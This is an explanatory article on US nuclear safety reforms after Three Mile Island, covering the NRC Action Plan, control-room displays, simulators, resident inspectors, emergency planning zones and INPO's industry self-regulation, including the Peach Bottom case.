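# Reforms after Three Mile Island: the NRC Action Plan and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

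## How the NRC turned the accident into an Action Plan

The Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown at a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 and remains the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It led to two lasting changes in the oversight of American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, gathered the findings of several inquiries into one list of tasks, the Action Plan. The electricity companies that run the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that evaluates its own members.

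### The accident and its causes

At about four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor stopped. The reactor went into a scram, a rapid emergency shutdown. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators did not realise this because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. Part of the core, the fuel at the centre of the reactor, overheated and melted. Only small amounts of radioactive material escaped from the plant.

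In the United States, the company that holds the NRC licence, the licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. At Three Mile Island this was Metropolitan Edison. The NRC, which began work in January 1975, sets the conditions, examines the operators, inspects and imposes fines. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1980 audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal agencies for Congress, described the agency's first five years as a time of cancelled plants and fast-growing public concern about safety. GAO called for more aggressive leadership.

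Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, Dartmouth College president John Kemeny. Its central conclusion, reported in October 1979, was that the main cause was "people-related problems and not equipment problems" (*Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, Physics Today). Regulators and companies had concentrated on hardware and neglected training, procedures and how people in a control room interpret what they see.

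The Kemeny Commission's findings on training were awkward for the NRC as well as for Metropolitan Edison. As Time reported in *Energy*, the commission found that the company's programme for control room operators met the NRC's rules, but that the rules themselves were "shallow". Stricter enforcement of those rules would therefore have changed little. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most that the law allowed.

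### Many inquiries, one list

The Kemeny Commission was the best known of several overlapping inquiries. The NRC had its own Special Inquiry Group, a Lessons Learned Task Force that looked for changes to make at other plants, and a Bulletins and Orders Task Force that handled the urgent instructions of the first months. President Carter formally responded to the Kemeny recommendations on 7 December 1979. Without a central list, a utility might have received several versions of the same demand, and the NRC might have lost track of recommendations that belonged to no particular office.

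The NRC had one steering group decide whether to adopt, change or reject each recommendation. It published the Action Plan in May 1980 as NUREG-0660 (NUREG is the prefix for the agency's technical reports). Tables in the second volume list each inquiry's recommendations beside the matching items in the plan, so that readers can trace what became of them (NRC, 1980). The Kemeny recommendations were the plan's principal basis, according to *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, a review the NRC published ten years after the accident.

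The plan has five chapters. Chapter I covers the training and examination of the people who run a plant, their procedures and the design of the control room. Chapter II covers siting and design, including how a plant should cope with a damaged or melted core. Chapter III covers emergency preparedness and protection from radiation. The last two chapters are about the NRC itself. Chapter IV covers enforcement, rulemaking and staff training, and Chapter V covers the agency's policy, organisation and management.

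Chapter V originally called for 17 separate actions by the commissioners. The staff decided that these were too closely connected to plan one by one and grouped them into seven subjects. The NRC published the revised chapter in the summer of 1980.

GAO reviewed the whole plan in draft that year. It counted 51 tasks, made up of about 177 actions, of which the Commission had already approved 67. The final version is close to this, with 52 task headings in the NRC's later register, 45 in the first four chapters and seven in the fifth. The number of actions is less certain because it depends on how finely the tasks are divided. One item, which covers the bulletins of spring and summer 1979, has 28 parts in the NRC's summary, and the agency had finished several of them before it published the plan. The Action Plan was therefore, to a fair extent, a record of decisions already made. The new work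 was in the other hundred or so actions, which the NRC could not do all at once.

### Which tasks came first

The NRC prioritized tasks by scoring each on six factors and adding up the points. Safety significance carried the most weight, with 100 points for high significance and 50 for medium. Tasks also scored higher if they were cheap, quick to complete, already under way, or aimed more at human performance than at equipment.

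Two hypothetical tasks show the effect. Suppose that the first is a revision of operator training. It is cheap and quick, work on it has begun, and its safety significance is medium. The second is a new piece of safety equipment of high significance, slow and costly to install, on which nobody has started. With safety significance as the first figure in each sum, the scores are:

| Hypothetical task | Points | Total |
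|---|---|---|
| Training revision, medium safety significance | 50 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 30 | 160 |
| New equipment, high safety significance | 100 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 120 |

The training revision ranks first, although it matters less for safety than the equipment. It scores 50 points lower on safety significance but 90 points higher on the five lesser factors combined. The equipment would need 60 points from those factors, instead of 20, to tie. Because all the points are added together, convenience can make up for lower safety significance. The NRC could have sorted the tasks by safety significance and used cost and speed only to break ties, which would have put the equipment first.

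This is hard to reconcile with the Kemeny commission's recommendation of a presumption in favour of any safety improvement whose costs did not clearly outweigh it. In its ten-year review the NRC said it fully agreed, and pointed to its amended 1988 rule on backfitting, the practice of requiring changes at plants that already have a licence. Under that rule the NRC ignores cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, and may weigh cost only for improvements beyond that level. A simple sum of points does not set a level of protection that plants must meet regardless of cost.

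GAO nevertheless judged the ranking system adequate, and there is a reasonable case for that view. The scores determined when tasks got attention, and a low score did not remove a task from the list. Quick improvements also start to reduce risk sooner. The emphasis on human performance matched what had gone wrong, since the core would very probably have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. The system's weakness was that a serious design fault could wait a long time behind easier work if it was expensive to fix.

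### How the plan became binding

A NUREG report creates no legal duty by itself. The NRC must issue an order, a licence condition or a rule to create one. After the accident, it moved to binding requirements in stages, and the first stage came long before there was any plan.

Between 1 April and 26 July 1979, the NRC's inspection office sent nine bulletins to different plants according to their reactor design. The plants replied in writing, and the NRC's Bulletins and Orders Task Force reviewed the replies and found them acceptable. The NRC also issued orders to plants with reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the damaged reactor.

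Later in 1979 the NRC's reactor licensing office wrote to the utilities, making the short-term recommendations of the Lessons Learned Task Force mandatory. It told them to expect more requirements once the Kemeny Commission and the Special Inquiry Group had finished. The utilities were therefore already making a first round of changes while the main investigations continued. In 1980 the NRC added a separate list of requirements for plants seeking an operating licence. It could press these plants' owners most easily, because they could not sell electricity from a finished plant without a licence.

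The NRC staff issued NUREG-0737 on 30 October 1980, though it is dated November. It put into one document every accident-related item that the Commission had approved for implementation by then. The plants themselves had to carry out these items, and the document explained how. It is easy to confuse with the Action Plan, NUREG-0660, which lists everything the NRC intended to do or study, including a good deal of work for its own staff.

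Parts of that explanation proved insufficient. Supplement 1, *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*, is a January 1983 letter from Eisenhut, the director of the NRC's licensing division, to plant owners and applicants. It sets out the approved requirements for emergency response capability and gives further guidance on safety parameter displays (screens showing the few readings that indicate whether a reactor is safe), reviews of control room design, and the instruments operators need during an accident.

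Other items became regulations. One task in Chapter III was to amend the federal rules on emergency planning, which the NRC later revised extensively. But not every item in the Action Plan led to a new requirement. The NRC's register of plan items has separate codes for items that NUREG-0737 made mandatory, items that led to a rule or similar regulatory product, items that the agency resolved without such a product, and items that it dropped.

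Under all these instruments, the NRC set out what a plant had to achieve, the licensee did the analysis and the work, and the NRC checked the result. GAO warned in its 1980 review that the plan relied heavily on industry in this way. It gave the example of two companies' control room reviews, one good and one bad. A regulator who checked only whether a review had taken place would have passed both.

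GAO's point is strong because the Kemeny Commission had found the same pattern in operator training, where a company met the rule and the rule achieved little. Two examples cannot show how common bad reviews were, but the NRC was still sending out clarification on control room reviews in 1983, which lends GAO's criticism some support. The agency had no obvious alternative, since it lacked the staff and the detailed knowledge of each plant to redesign dozens of control rooms itself. The plan's success would depend on the quality of the NRC's inspections and on how seriously the companies took the job, and INPO's founders set out to address the second of these.

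### What the NRC did not do

The Kemeny Commission had also asked for changes to the regulator, but the record of action on those is thinner. This is partly because the NRC cannot rewrite the statute that created it, and several of the recommendations required Congress to act. The wording of Chapter V reflects this limit, with tasks to study the agency's top management, the need for legislation, and whether to give up duties unrelated to safety.

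The Kemeny Commission wanted to free the NRC from responsibilities that distracted it from safety, but the NRC decided to keep its reviews of nuclear exports, its antitrust reviews and its environmental duties. For exports, it argued that Congress had expressed a firm belief in thorough review by an independent agency as recently as 1978.

The Kemeny Commission also wanted to strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time experts that advises the NRC. It proposed letting the panel start a rulemaking on any general safety issue it identified and join licensing hearings as a party. Since 1981 the panel has instead been able to recommend a rule, and the NRC must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses or defers. The NRC rejected the role in hearings, and so did the panel, which argued that litigation would damage its independence as a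 group of advisers. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted to strengthen the panel's staff, but the staff shrank during the 1980s as the NRC's resources declined.

The Kemeny Commission proposed a standing committee of up to 15 presidential appointees, including members of the general public, to monitor the NRC and the industry and report at least once a year. In March 1980, President Carter created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee led by Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, who had served on the Kemeny Commission. The committee was abolished after it issued a report on reactor licensing in July 1981.

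Congress returned to the matter in 1984 and told the NRC to study whether an independent body should investigate serious events at nuclear facilities. The NRC hired Brookhaven National Laboratory, which found the agency's investigations technically competent but still recommended an office of nuclear safety, established by law, whose director would report directly to the commissioners. The NRC adopted many of Brookhaven's smaller suggestions but declined to support the new office, arguing that its Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, set up in 1979, already provided an independent check. This argument is not very convincing, because that office was separate from the licensing offices but reported to the same executive director.

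The largest recommendation that the NRC turned down was to replace the five commissioners who head it with a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission* concluded that the NRC, as then constituted, lacked the organisational and management capabilities to pursue safety effectively. Under its proposal, an administrator from outside the NRC would head a new agency in the executive branch. The president would appoint the administrator with the Senate's consent, for a substantial term that did not coincide with the president's own, and could remove them at any time.

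Four of the five commissioners then in office, who had an interest in the outcome, opposed the idea. They thought the problem was the chairman's unclear authority, which modest legislation and internal changes could fix. Joseph Hendrie, the chairman at the time of the accident, also pointed out that the change would substantially affect how the NRC worked, since it would no longer have a five-member body to make final decisions in contested cases. That matters because five people who decide together are harder for a president or a company to pressure than one who can lose the job overnight. But it is a better argument for keeping a panel to judge cases and write rules than for having five people manage an agency.

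As a compromise, President Carter sent Congress a plan that strengthened the chairman but left some powers with all five commissioners. Congress did not disapprove it, and it became law as Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980. The chairman became the NRC's principal executive officer and official spokesman, with authority over the executive director who runs the staff. The five commissioners together kept control of policy, rules, orders and the judging of cases. In a defined emergency, the chairman now acts for the whole Commission. This change responded to the Kemeny Commission's criticism that the NRC had reacted to the accident "in an atmosphere of uncertainty".

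The proposal for a single administrator came back in 1988, when the Senate passed a bill to adopt it, but the House of Representatives did not act on the bill. By the NRC's ten-year review, opinion among the commissioners had shifted, and three of the five supported a single administrator, with certain qualifications, while two were opposed.

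## What changed at the plants: displays, simulators, resident inspectors and emergency zones

While Congress and the commissioners argued over who should run the NRC, the companies were changing their plants. Four of the changes addressed failures in the 1979 accident: the operators could not make sense of their instruments, their training had not prepared them, the NRC had nobody at the site, and officials had no tested plan for evacuating the public.

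### Safety parameter displays

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes of the accident, and the operators had no quick way to tell which ones mattered. According to *Experience in the review of utility control room design review*, the Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for tolerating outdated control room technology. The NRC responded by requiring a safety parameter display system at every plant.

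The display must let operators judge whether the nuclear reaction is under control, whether the core is getting enough cooling, whether the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water are intact, and what conditions are like inside the containment building. Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737 also calls for radioactivity readings. The display must run continuously, be placed where operators can easily see it, and be isolated from the safety systems.

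A display with only a few readings helps because people under stress tend to settle on one explanation and stop checking it. At Three Mile Island the operators trusted an instrument that suggested there was too much water. A screen showing core temperature beside cooling-system pressure would have contradicted it, because the water was hot enough to boil at that pressure.

Each company also had to review its whole control room. It listed the tasks that operators might have to perform, worked out what information and controls each task needed, and compared these with what was on the panels. It then sent the NRC its proposed changes and justified any safety-significant defect it planned to leave uncorrected. According to *Task I.D*, the NRC's register entry on control rooms, the agency did not want this review to delay the display. That brought displays in sooner, but a company could choose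 a screen before it had worked out what its operators needed.

The emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. In 1979 an operator had to diagnose the event first and then pick the matching procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the plant's key procedures were also inadequate, including the one for a loss of cooling water. The new procedures are "symptom-based", which means the crew makes the plant stable and safe before looking for the cause. A crew working this way could keep the core covered with water without knowing that a valve had stuck open. The display shows the conditions the crew needs to watch.

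The NRC expected better procedures to reduce operator error far more than a new standard on control room design would. In *Task I.C*, the NRC's register entry on procedures, analysts assumed that better procedures of every kind would cut errors by operating staff by 30%. At a representative pressurised-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, that lowered the calculated rate of core melts from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. The staff attributed about three quarters of the benefit to the emergency procedures. Analysts assumed that the control room standard would cut operator error by only 3%. Both percentages were assumptions used in the calculations and do not measure any actual reduction in error.

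The evidence on the displays is better, but unfavorable. The NRC's ten-year review reported in 1989 that every control room had one except three awaiting installation and one plant with an exemption. That April the agency sent the industry a status report, NUREG-1342, with a covering letter, *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989). The staff had evaluated the displays at 57 reactors and found that "a large percentage" did not meet the requirements. The letter named only twelve reactors with a fully satisfactory display. *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective by an NRC author, reports that about 70% of the displays that companies had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. The audits behind that figure found no serious safety concerns.

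Part of the explanation is that the NRC had written the requirement as a set of principles and left the design to each company. Some companies had also acted early. One owner bought its display in May 1980, six months before NUREG-0737, and nine years later could not certify that the display complied. Operators had to check lower-level screens and a separate radiation monitor for readings missing from the main screen. The owner argued that this was good enough, and it may have been, but it lost some of the benefit of having the readings in one place.

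The NRC's remedy was mild. It gave companies 90 days to certify that their displays complied, promise modifications on a schedule, or explain why they could do neither and what they would do instead. Companies that certified their displays had to keep a completed checklist and photographs for three years. The NRC was relying on companies to check their own work, although its audits had just shown that many had declared noncompliant displays operational. The NRC's register still lists Supplement 1 as the source of the requirement.

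### Simulators and the licensing examination

Before the accident, Metropolitan Edison trained its operators partly through a contract with Babcock & Wilcox, whose instructors did not know the plant's exact procedures. Trainees practised on a simulator, a mock control console that imitates a reactor's behaviour, but it differed significantly from the console they would operate.

The simulators then in use for pressurised-water reactors also could not predict events in which water boils inside the main cooling system, according to Scroggins (1980) in *Action Plan Safety Bases*, a set of notes from the NRC's research office. Water boiled this way at Three Mile Island, so even an instructor who had thought of the accident in advance could not have staged it realistically.

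If engineers had calculated a few such accidents on a large computer and loaded the results into the simulator, it could not have responded when a trainee did something unexpected. The number of cases also grows quickly. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, without counting the crew's possible responses. Scroggins therefore wanted simulators to calculate the response of the whole plant at least as fast as events would really unfold. The NRC planned to try special-purpose computers from the aerospace industry, which it expected to run an existing model of a boiling-water reactor 10 to 30 times faster than real time.

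The NRC did not issue a binding rule until May 1987, when it revised 10 CFR Part 55, its regulation on operator licences. By March 1991, twelve years after the accident, every plant had to have either a simulator certified to match its own control room or another simulation facility that the NRC had approved. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test. The pass mark for the written examination rose to 80% overall, with at least 70% in each section, so candidates could no longer offset ignorance of one subject with high marks in the others. Operators then retrain in cycles of no more than two years, with an operating test every year. INPO accredits the courses.

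The training emphasizes diagnosing complicated events with more than one fault. It is harder to say how well this prepares a crew for events nobody has scripted. A certified simulator must be able to reproduce events that have already happened at that plant, which is a sensible minimum because serious accidents often have precedents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of instrument that later misled the Three Mile Island crew showed the water level rising there too. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. Modern simulator training would very probably have prepared the crew for this one, provided that someone had passed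 on the lesson from Davis-Besse.

Simulator training is more limited as preparation for a new kind of accident, because the simulator contains only the physics and faults that its designers put in, the instructor chooses from those, and the crew knows it is in a drill. Some habits can carry over, such as comparing one instrument with another and protecting the core before explaining the fault. The symptom-based procedures also help because they do not depend on anyone recognising the event. But an examiner cannot test a crew on an accident that no one has imagined, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that the crew could handle one.

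According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the licensing changes that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would amend eight parts of its regulations, but not Part 55, which covers operator licences.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC began posting resident inspectors to plants in 1978, but it had none at Three Mile Island. Its first staff reached the site from a regional office about six hours after the accident began. Over the following decade the agency put at least one inspector at every reactor site, and most sites had more than one.

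A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the logs and asking the shift what has changed overnight. The inspector sits in on the plant's planning meetings, watches tests and repairs, and walks through the buildings to check that standby safety equipment is ready to run. The inspector also spends much of the week reviewing problems the company has found itself, to see whether it has fixed the cause or only the symptom. Inspectors also visit the plant at night and at weekends.

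Inspectors who visit from a regional office see a plant that has had time to prepare. Resident inspectors are there every week, so they know how the plant normally runs and are more likely to notice when a pump is out of service for too long or a crew has started to tolerate a nuisance alarm. They can also raise concerns with the plant's managers at once.

This familiarity is also a risk. An inspector who works beside the plant's staff for years, and may live in the same small town, can come to accept the plant's habits as reasonable. To guard against this, the NRC rotates inspectors, normally allowing them no more than seven years at one site. A shorter limit would protect better, but the agency would lose more of the detailed knowledge that makes resident inspectors useful.

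Teams from outside the plant are a second safeguard. After the accident, the NRC introduced a type of inspection in which engineers examine the design, maintenance, testing and operation of a single safety system. A resident inspector, who has to cover the whole plant, could not do this alone. Enforcement also grew, from four fines to reactor owners totalling $58,000 in 1977 to 52 totalling about $3.6 million in 1987. The average fine rose from $14,500 to about $69,000. In the meantime, Congress had raised the maximum fine and the NRC had adopted a formal enforcement policy, so the increase does not show that inspectors were finding more problems.

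Inspectors stationed at a plant full time can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered a deep corrosion cavity in the reactor's lid that the NRC's resident inspectors had not found.

Each operating plant still has two resident inspectors, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). To cut inspection hours, the agency wants the residents to do more targeted inspections while it sends smaller regional teams less often. It also plans to do some inspections remotely where documents and interviews are enough. These changes keep the inspectors who know each plant best but reduce the number of visiting inspectors who have no relationship with its staff. Those visitors are a large part of the protection against residents growing too close to the people they inspect.

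### Emergency planning zones

On 30 March 1979, the third day of the accident, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Many other people also left, while local officials were still drawing up plans for a wider evacuation. In a report also dated 30 March, GAO recommended that the NRC not license any new plant until it had agreed to the emergency plans for the surrounding area. The NRC's proposed rule later that year followed the recommendation.

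The emergency zone distances also predated the accident. A task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed them in December 1978, and the NRC made them binding in a rule that took effect in November 1980. Within about 10 miles of a plant, officials must have plans to protect people from a passing cloud of radioactive material by telling them to stay indoors or leave. Within about 50 miles, they must have plans to keep contaminated food, milk and water off the market. The second zone can be much larger because officials can restrict food supplies without moving people.

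The task force did not design the zones around one particular accident. It wanted to reduce doses across a wide range of accidents that could expose the public to more than the EPA's protective action guides, as the NRC (1997) later explained. These guides are the projected doses at which officials should act, and they correspond roughly to one rem, about three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The federal planning guidance gives four reasons for the 10-mile radius:

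- In the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for, doses beyond 10 miles would stay below the guides.
- The same would be true of most accidents in which the core melts.
- In the worst core melts, doses beyond 10 miles could exceed the guides but would generally not be immediately life-threatening.
- Detailed plans for 10 miles would give officials a base from which to expand the response.

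The radius therefore reflects a judgement about where advance planning matters most, and the danger can extend beyond it. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the radius is too small, noting that in March 2011 the US government advised Americans within 50 miles of Japan's Fukushima plant to leave. The NRC responds that officials can expand the response if they need to. Whether that works depends heavily on how much time they have and whether towns 15 or 20 miles away could follow an instruction they had never practised.

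Plants classify an emergency at one of four levels, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency". The top level applies when severe core damage or melting is happening or about to happen and the containment might also fail. It also applies when the company has lost physical control of the plant in an attack. Each level has its own trigger readings, so operators do not have to debate how serious the situation is. In a general emergency, the company recommends what the public should do, but the governor or another official decides. Sirens or other systems then alert people within the 10-mile zone.

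The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges whether state and local plans are adequate, while the NRC judges the company's plan and decides on the licence. Every two years the company, the state and the local authorities hold a joint exercise, which both agencies assess afterwards. The federal government did not adopt one Kemeny Commission recommendation, to keep regional stocks of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, for the public. A 1985 federal policy left that decision to the states because evacuation seemed a better use of money.

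Emergency planning assumes that local governments will take part. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island. The county declined to adopt a plan, and New York State supported it. The NRC could not license the plant without a workable emergency plan for the public, so the county seemed to have a veto over a federal decision.

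The Long Island Lighting Company, which owned Shoreham, wrote its own emergency plan and assigned its own employees to carry it out. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could license a plant based on such a plan. Under what it calls "realism", the NRC now assumes that in a real emergency state and local officials would do their best to protect the public and would generally follow the company's plan. If their response is still not enough, FEMA can add federal help.

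This is plausible as a view of officials' motives, since no county executive would ignore a real release of radiation to make a point, but it is much less convincing about their competence. Officials who have refused to train or take part in exercises would be improvising. A later NRC study modelled accidents at two representative sites, and in every analysis the population received a lower total dose with a formal emergency programme than with an improvised response.

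The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant over to the state for dismantling, and it never operated commercially. The new rule had removed the county's veto over the licence, but it did not make the plant politically viable.

The NRC now proposes to loosen the fixed distances. Under the changes it announced on 1 July (NRC, 2026), any type of reactor could use performance-based emergency planning, with a zone to suit its design. Small modular reactors and some other designs can already do this. Under the existing rules for those designs, the zone covers the area where people could receive more than one rem within 96 hours of a credible accident and would need protection arranged in advance. For a small reactor, that area might end at the site fence.

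Companies would still have to give reasonable assurance that they and the authorities can protect the public. Power Magazine reports that companies would have more freedom over alert systems, changes to their plans, and the exercises they hold before starting up. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners should have a final rule to review around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The case for this is good at a reactor that holds far less radioactive material than a conventional plant, because the 10-mile radius came from studies of large reactors. The case is weaker for large plants, because the size of the zone would depend on a calculation of which accidents are credible, and few people before 1979 would have included the accident at Three Mile Island.

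Evacuation itself can also do harm. In June 2020, Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency would probably do more good than harm, counting the health risks of the actions as well as those of radiation. He also asked for studies of what happens to people who have to live away from home. In *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), the NRC agreed to consider these points in its rulemaking, and its 2026 proposal adopts the principle that protective actions should do more good than harm.

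The concern is serious, because authorities in Fukushima prefecture have linked more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the upheaval after the 2011 disaster. One reply is that the EPA already accounted for the risks of evacuation when it set the dose levels for its guides, although McKenna argues that the evidence has changed since then. Another is that officials do not have to evacuate an entire 10-mile planning zone and may well tell most people in it to stay indoors. The harm from evacuation is therefore a reason to order fewer evacuations, but it gives little reason to shrink the planning zone. Frail patients are safest when a hospital has arranged transport and a destination in advance, and a hospital outside a smaller zone would have less reason to do so.

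## How INPO regulates its own members

The NRC can enforce its rules on control rooms, training and emergency plans by fining a company or ordering it to shut a plant. INPO can do neither, and the companies it evaluates fund it. Yet Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

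### What INPO is

INPO is a not-for-profit company in Atlanta. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and utility chief executives make up its board. It has about 300 staff and borrows some 60 more from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its senior executives.

Unlike a trade association, INPO does not speak for its members in public. The Nuclear Energy Institute does that for the nuclear industry. INPO's former chief executive James Ellis told World Nuclear News, in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, that INPO "cannot act as an advocate". It has not always kept to this, as in 1984, when its president lobbied the NRC against a rule on training.

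INPO sets standards for how its members should work and visits plants to check that they comply. The standards range from broad statements, such as *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), to instructions issued after a particular mishap. When an event at one plant holds a lesson for the others, INPO issues a report at one of four levels, and members must act on the recommendations in the top two. No such system existed in 1977, when the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island.

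INPO's authority comes from its members' chief executives, not from statute. The NRC enforces a legal minimum, whereas INPO measures plants against a higher standard that it calls excellence. INPO also examines how a company's head office runs its plants, which the NRC does not usually do.

The utilities had the idea for INPO before the Kemeny Commission did, although some accounts describe it as the industry's response to the Commission. They began planning it within months of the accident. By October 1979 the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force had written that INPO would accredit training programmes, according to the NRC's history *Training and Qualification*. The Kemeny Commission endorsed INPO that same month as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants, and INPO opened in December. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, gives much of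 the credit to one strong leader, Bill Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about once every two years, or sooner if it has concerns. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends two weeks on site, observing work and reviewing data. The visitors from other plants do the same jobs as the people they observe, so they are hard to mislead and can take good ideas back to their own plants.

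Each evaluator works from written objectives. Field notes from a December 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, survive because INPO's president, Zack Pate, later attached them to a letter. One objective was for managers to monitor the station's activities. The evaluator found that managers were not involved enough in daily work, noted a related finding from the year before, and recommended that they watch operations and maintenance more often.

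The team presents its findings at an exit meeting with the company's top executives. INPO then sends a report listing strengths and "areas for improvement", and the plant's managers reply in writing to say what they will do.

INPO also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, gives five scores, though some descriptions give the scale as 1 to 4. In the 1980s INPO called a 5 "marginal".

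The public never sees INPO's grades, but the plants' chief executives meet once a year in a closed session where INPO ranks the plants from best to worst. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal units.

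Between visits, INPO monitors each station through the operating data that the station must report every month. One INPO employee watches about six stations and works with their managers when performance slips. INPO sorts stations into four categories by how much attention they need, and it can require a recovery plan from those in the most serious category, "Special Focus". Just under 70% of stations were in the lightest category in January 2026, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. Because INPO assigns the categories itself, it could reach that target by judging more leniently.

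### What INPO can do to a weak performer

A chief executive whose plant comes last has to sit through the ranking in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to them professionally. They also have a financial reason to care, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, considers INPO's judgements. In 1984 NEIL made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, the company that ran Peach Bottom. Ellis lists insurance rates among the reasons INPO's grades matter. Because NEIL is a mutual, a badly run plant also puts the other members' money at risk.

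If a company still does not comply, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the company's chief executive, then with its board of directors, or call the company before INPO's board. INPO can also make sure the NRC learns of the problem. These steps are more powerful than a poor grade because they reach people who can dismiss the company's chief executive or close the plant. At Peach Bottom, INPO eventually went to the directors and asked the company to show INPO's criticisms to the NRC.

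### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO found that Peach Bottom's performance was declining, and it told Philadelphia Electric's two top executives that managers there were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and recorded 431 shortfalls, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a rating of 5.

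Everett's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate wrote again. In April 1986 Pate met Everett privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar events had already happened at other plants, but nobody had trained Peach Bottom's operators on them. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met Everett that November. INPO's next evaluation raised the plant's rating to a 4.

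Five months after that evaluation, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned of this from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had told the company's managers first, without success. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the order was also issued because plant and corporate managers had failed to find and correct the problem.

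Philadelphia Electric continued to blame the trouble on bad operators at one plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of its directors that any improvements were unlikely to last without change at head office. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5. When the team reported to Everett, he asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, then relented. Witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

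Pate then wrote to the directors' committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. The company sent it to the NRC on 29 January and accepted that its earlier programmes had failed. Its president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public, according to TMIA (2019). That August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

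INPO correctly identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings changed very little. NEIL's right to see the evaluation reports throughout did not force a change either. By the time INPO's letter had an effect, the plant had been shut for nine months and the directors had formed a special committee. The letter probably hastened Austin's departure and shifted the blame from the control room to head office, where it belonged. INPO would have been much less likely to achieve this if the NRC had left the plant running.

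### Should INPO's reports be secret?

People living near Peach Bottom could not have known that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade. INPO argues that this secrecy is necessary because workers and managers will speak frankly only if their words stay within the industry.

A federal appeals court considered this argument in a case about a different kind of document, INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. INPO gave these reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents but exempts confidential commercial information.

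In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Buckley, 1992), the court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not normally publish it. The court reasoned that sources will probably stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidence.

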